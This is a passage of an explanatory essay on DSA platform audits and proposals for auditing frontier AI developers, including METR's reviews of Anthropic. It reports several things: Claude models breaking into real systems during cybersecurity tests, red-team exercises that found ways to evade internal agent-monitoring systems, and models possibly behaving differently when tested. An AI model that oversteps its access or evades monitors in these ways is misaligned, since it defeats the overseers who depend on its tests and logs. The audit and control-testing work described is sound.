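The second round looked better on paper. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms itself, analyzed the reports on 23 services:

| Share of conclusions on individual duties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors no longer reached any negative conclusions on recommender systems, though they still wanted platforms to disclose more about how they weigh different factors. Platforms did worst at promptly telling people the decision on content they had reported and how to challenge that decision. On that duty, 43% of the reports were negative.

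Some of the improvement may be real, because platforms had another year to fix their procedures. But part of it comes from changes in who was audited and by whom. Four of the services in KPMG's analysis were new. Zornetta counted nine failures for X in the first round. X then changed auditors, and its second audit reached no negative conclusions on individual duties. The overall opinion on X was still negative because of the number of investigations, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of the same problem.

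Wikipedia, by contrast, had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025. Its first result was a little odd, since the auditor found it compliant with a rule on report templates before the templates were in force. Wikipedia may have become worse at complying, but it seems at least as likely that the first audit was too lenient.

The scope of the audits is also growing. When a platform signs a voluntary code of conduct, the auditor must check those commitments too. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that five of the seven platforms that had signed the hate speech code included results for it in their 2025 audits. Auditors start checking the disinformation code in the third round.

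*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) noted on 1 December 2026 that some documents from that round had not yet appeared. The clearest change Scott and Jahangir found is in the protection of minors, where most companies now compare their procedures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. These guidelines give auditors a firmer basis for judgment than a platform's own definitions.

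After its auditor, FTI, found it non-compliant on protecting minors, Pornhub still refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument and found Pornhub non-compliant again the following year.

Platforms also give generative AI more attention in their own risk assessments. In 2025 most of them treated AI as an emerging threat, and they now consider it across many kinds of harm. X is under investigation over sexual images that its Grok chatbot allegedly made of people without their consent. In its assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly discusses images made elsewhere. An auditor who checks only that X considered the risk might accept this, but one who compares the assessment with X's own products would have reason to ask why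 X didn't say more about Grok.

### Have regulators used the audits?

*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the European Commission and national authorities reviewed the first risk assessments and audits to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks.

The audits' effect on enforcement is much less clear. According to KPMG, the Commission had sent 58 formal requests for information by January 2026, which led to 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with binding commitments from the company and one with a fine. An audit may have prompted some of those requests, but the Commission makes its own findings and doesn't need an auditor's opinion to open a case. Its regulation describes audits as one of several sources of information.

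The disclaimers also limit how much the Commission can learn from the audits. In *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the European Commission announces that Meta will make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. EY's first audit of Facebook gave no conclusion on several of the duties concerned. Albert noted in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally said whether such disclaimers are acceptable. Until it does, auditors have little reason to stop using them.

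The audits will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Under the European Commission's regulation, the first audited period starts four months after the company receives notice, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start. The first report on ChatGPT should therefore be complete by about December 2027. According to the regulation's recitals, the auditor of an application built on large language models should begin with the company's controls and add tests of the system where the controls are weak or inconclusive. The auditor will again largely decide how much testing to do.

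## What can auditors verify about frontier AI developers?

An auditor with good access can verify many of the facts behind a frontier developer's safety claims, such as whether it ran a test, which model it tested, and whether its public report matches its private one. Nobody can yet verify with much confidence that the risk of a catastrophe is low. Access is harder to get than in the DSA audits, because anyone can open an account on YouTube, while a developer's riskiest model may be one that only its own staff use.

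### Why an audit has to cover the whole company

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to support its conclusion that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals that nobody intended). Some concern the models, for example that they probably don't have strong hidden capabilities. Others concern the company, such as how likely it is to catch or stop a model that misbehaves while staff are using it. The evidence includes how Anthropic monitors internal use, reviews changes to its code and protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The report also covers an unreleased model, slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, that an auditor would have missed by testing only the public products.

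Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. Besides configuration drift, they describe three ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved system, while the company runs other versions with fewer safeguards for its staff or for particular customers.
- The parts are safe but the assembly isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when it works as an agent with access to other software.
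- The product is secure but the weights aren't. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft.

Incidents at Anthropic show how much auditors depend on a company's records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for the evaluator METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident.

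Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. The wider search found all four again, which is some evidence that it worked. But a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. An auditor would want to test the search by planting invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

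### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which outside auditors with deep access to private information check a developer's safety and security claims. The auditors would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the paper's authors, including three at METR, work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they have a stake in the idea. Not every author endorses every part of the proposal.

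The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each, the auditors would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing. If a developer's records account for only 80% of the computing it used, the rest might have gone to a model that the auditors don't know about. Examining governance helps auditors decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, they should know whether the person who wrote a safety document also had a deadline for releasing the model.

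The proposal is mainly for companies that keep their weights private. Once a company publishes its weights, other people can remove the safeguards, and an audit of the company can't cover what they do afterwards.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What auditors still assume | Feasible when? (estimated in January 2026) |
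|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, "limited" | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, a few internal documents, key staff | Most of what the company tells them is true | Already, in pilots |
| AAL-2, "moderate" | Months; $1 million or more | Models with the safeguards removed, samples of logs, safety documents, past incidents, staff from several departments | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
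| AAL-3, "high" | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with the right to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, "very high" | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident computing records and surprise inspections | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

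If a developer says it tested its new model before release and found that it couldn't help with serious cyberattacks, auditors at AAL-1 might run their own tests for three weeks and report that they found no such ability. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of the company's tests, check that managers followed the release procedure, and compare the tested model statistically with the one customers use. At AAL-3, they would monitor the company's computing to make sure there was no other large model. At AAL-4, they would check the hardware for tampering, in case the company had faked its computing records.

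The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It assumed that large investments would begin soon when it set dates for the two highest levels. Some of the necessary tools are still at an early stage. For example, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

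The AALs differ from limited and reasonable assurance, though they are easy to confuse. Under ISAE 3000, the level describes how well the evidence supports a conclusion, however narrow the claim. An AAL also reflects how much of the company the auditors examined and how much dishonesty they guarded against. An auditor might need only three weeks to give reasonable assurance that a developer ran a particular test before a release. That conclusion would be more reliable than a typical AAL-1 finding, but readers would learn much less about the system from it.

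AAL-1 may not reach limited assurance on some claims, because the auditors rely heavily on the company's own statements, which are not sufficient evidence by themselves under ISAE 3000. Brundage and colleagues concede that people in other fields might not call this work an audit. AAL-4 is more demanding than reasonable assurance. It draws on arms control verification, where inspectors have to assume that a government may be hiding something. An ISAE 3000 auditor, by contrast, can usually accept a document as genuine unless there is reason to doubt it.

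### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has done much of the published work that comes closest to these audits. It has reviewed Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk since October 2025. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

In a May 2026 review, METR found weaknesses by closely reading Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. Part of the case rested on a small survey about how staff used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the company's report alone. It agreed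 because of later evidence, including its own tests.

METR published its original review alongside an updated one that reflected the changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers can see what was wrong at first. An ISAE 3000 report normally wouldn't show this, because a company that corrects a misstatement in time can get a clean conclusion.

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's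 methods would detect a higher risk.

This conclusion could expire quickly, because a more capable model would remove the main reason for it.

The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not check it against the company's records. Even this limited access was useful, because the internal version contained examples withheld from the public that made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

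Anthropic had the right to redact or block METR's review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But the right to block a review matters even when it isn't used, because readers can't know whether a company has blocked others. The criticism in this review is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates unfavorable findings.

### METR's November assessment

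For the November assessment, METR tried to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the increase came from AI doing research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They did about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

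METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score:

| Estimate | How many times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
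| Main result | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Result when METR included other developers' models | 1.4 |

The choice of method made more difference than the statistical error did. The low end of the range means hardly any acceleration. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to these tests than its competitors' are. The share of the acceleration due to AI is even less certain, and METR guessed about 80%.

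Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The missing material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), so readers can't judge for themselves how long the acceleration might last. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, and it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

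METR's access was most valuable for comparing Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

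An assurance auditor would have good reason to ask for the same change. If a company's best estimate is just below a threshold, but the company thinks the true value may well be above it, the public should know both facts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

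### Were these assurance engagements?

Neither was an ISAE 3000 engagement, but the November assessment came closer than the October review:

| Element | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Three parties | Anthropic, METR and the public, but Anthropic could block publication | The same parties; Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Subject matter | Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low | How fast Anthropic was improving its models, and why |
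| Criteria | METR's judgement; there is no established test for "low" risk | A defined index for the speed, but mostly judgement for the cause |
| Evidence | One internal report | Eleven weeks of data and interviews |
| Written report | Public and unredacted, with clear reservations | Public, with ranges, but without most of the best evidence |

The October review most resembles an expert opinion on a document. In November, METR took the measurements itself, much as an auditor does in a direct engagement. Its access was closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, though it investigated one question rather than the whole company. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor would also have had to test whether Anthropic's data was complete.

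The main estimate is 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so no careful auditor would give reasonable assurance that the figure was below two, or that it was above two. An auditor might accept a claim worded as "faster than before, and probably by about a factor of two".

METR's independence is open to question. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Under the accountants' ethics code, these would be familiarity threats, and an accounting firm would probably have to keep some of the staff with such ties off the work. But METR doesn't depend on fees from Anthropic. It announced in August that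 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Anthropic has since promised better terms. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news article, that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Under these terms, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

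These terms fix the most obvious weakness of the October review. They don't fully answer Gyges, because Anthropic chose the evaluator and could presumably end the arrangement.

### What the law will require

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to have independent audits. Its SB 315 requires large developers to have one every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Other rules, such as those in California and New York, rely more on disclosure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

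| Rules | Status | What developers must do | Independent audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Broadly similar duties, plus the audit | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
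| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | No, but signatories agree to use outside evaluators in many cases |

A safety framework is a company's own description of how it manages catastrophic risks. California requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but a developer could report that it used none. For models with systemic risk, the EU code goes further and normally requires signatories to have qualified outsiders test the model, though this is narrower than auditing the company. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for an evaluator and can't find one.

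The value of the Illinois audits will depend heavily on their scope. If an auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own framework, a weak framework could earn a better report than a strict one. The same can happen in the EU's audits when platforms are judged by their own definitions. It therefore helps to read the framework before the auditor's conclusion.

Anyone relying on an audit should also check which risks it covers. Brundage and colleagues compared the rules that existed in January with their own four risk categories. The California and New York rules fully covered information security, partly covered misuse and unintended behavior, and left out social harms such as emotional dependence. The EU code fully covered the first three and partly covered social harms. If the Illinois audits follow the California and New York rules, a developer could receive a clean report without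 anyone having checked whether its chatbot is good for lonely teenagers.

Finding **qualified auditors** is also difficult because no established body accredits auditors of frontier AI, and few organisations are skilled in both assurance and model testing. A joint team could do the audit if one member takes responsibility for the conclusion. How useful the law is to readers will also depend on how strictly the state applies its rules on independence.

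Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and **publishing** a summary or redacted version. The November assessment shows how much a redacted version can leave out. Illinois auditors could at least follow METR in listing the important evidence they can't discuss and saying how far their conclusions depend on it.

Congress may add federal rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

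- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue alongside them. The evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would have an advantage over METR, because a company couldn't dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. But the government would have to find people with the right skills and pay enough to keep them.

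### Where the evidence runs out

Even with generous access, auditors don't have time to look at everything. METR's November team spent about six person-months on a single question. Auditors covering a whole company would have to rely on samples and on its staff to tell them where to look. Under AAL-2, the proposal's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, they could still miss an undisclosed training run or a long-running effort to hide something.

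The tests are also immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model's good score on an alignment test may only mean that it learned to pass such tests in training. (Cotra works at METR but was expressing personal views.) Models may also behave differently when tested, so good results are weaker evidence of how they behave in normal use.

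Auditors could rely more on a company's monitoring if they knew how much misbehavior it misses. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a similar result. These control tests are useful because an auditor who knows that an agent can evade the monitoring won't treat an empty incident log as strong evidence that nothing happened. But they can't show that the monitoring works after the company has fixed those weaknesses.

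Secrecy affects readers more than auditors. METR saw the evidence behind its November conclusions, but other researchers can't tell whether it interpreted that evidence well. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. In ordinary assurance, by contrast, readers trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing the working papers. They have more reason to trust an accountant, whose methods are well established and whose work an inspector may check, than an AI evaluator, whose field is still inventing its methods.

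### Should audits be mandatory?

The best argument against mandatory audits is that they may be premature. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra sees value in audits, but would first have outside investigators produce much more evidence about the risk. If a law forces auditors to give a conclusion anyway, they may only check paperwork. A clean report could reassure the public without making anyone safer, and a company might spend its time on the auditor's checklist instead of on more serious problems.

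Critics can also point to the danger of giving more people access to secrets. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. An auditor with access to several developers' weights or research plans would be a much more attractive target.

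Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost such a company at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Its staff would also have to spend time on the audit, and several states might eventually demand slightly different audits. The same audit could be a serious burden for a small developer, which is a good reason for a revenue threshold.

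Supporters of mandatory audits can reply that a developer expecting a bad result can decline a voluntary audit, and that a careful developer that pays for one bears a cost its competitors avoid. Brundage and colleagues also argue that audits become more useful when many companies take part, because auditors can compare practices and spread the good ones. Gyges's criticism of METR also supports a legal requirement, if the law gives auditors access that the company can't withdraw.

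Claims about AI systems can be too vague to audit, so the claims should be chosen carefully. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether the tested model matches the released one, whether the company reported every incident in its records, and whether its public report leaves out important doubts in the private version. These checks don't require a settled science of AI risk. A law that required auditors to certify that a model is "safe" would be a mistake, because an honest auditor today would usually have to issue a disclaimer.
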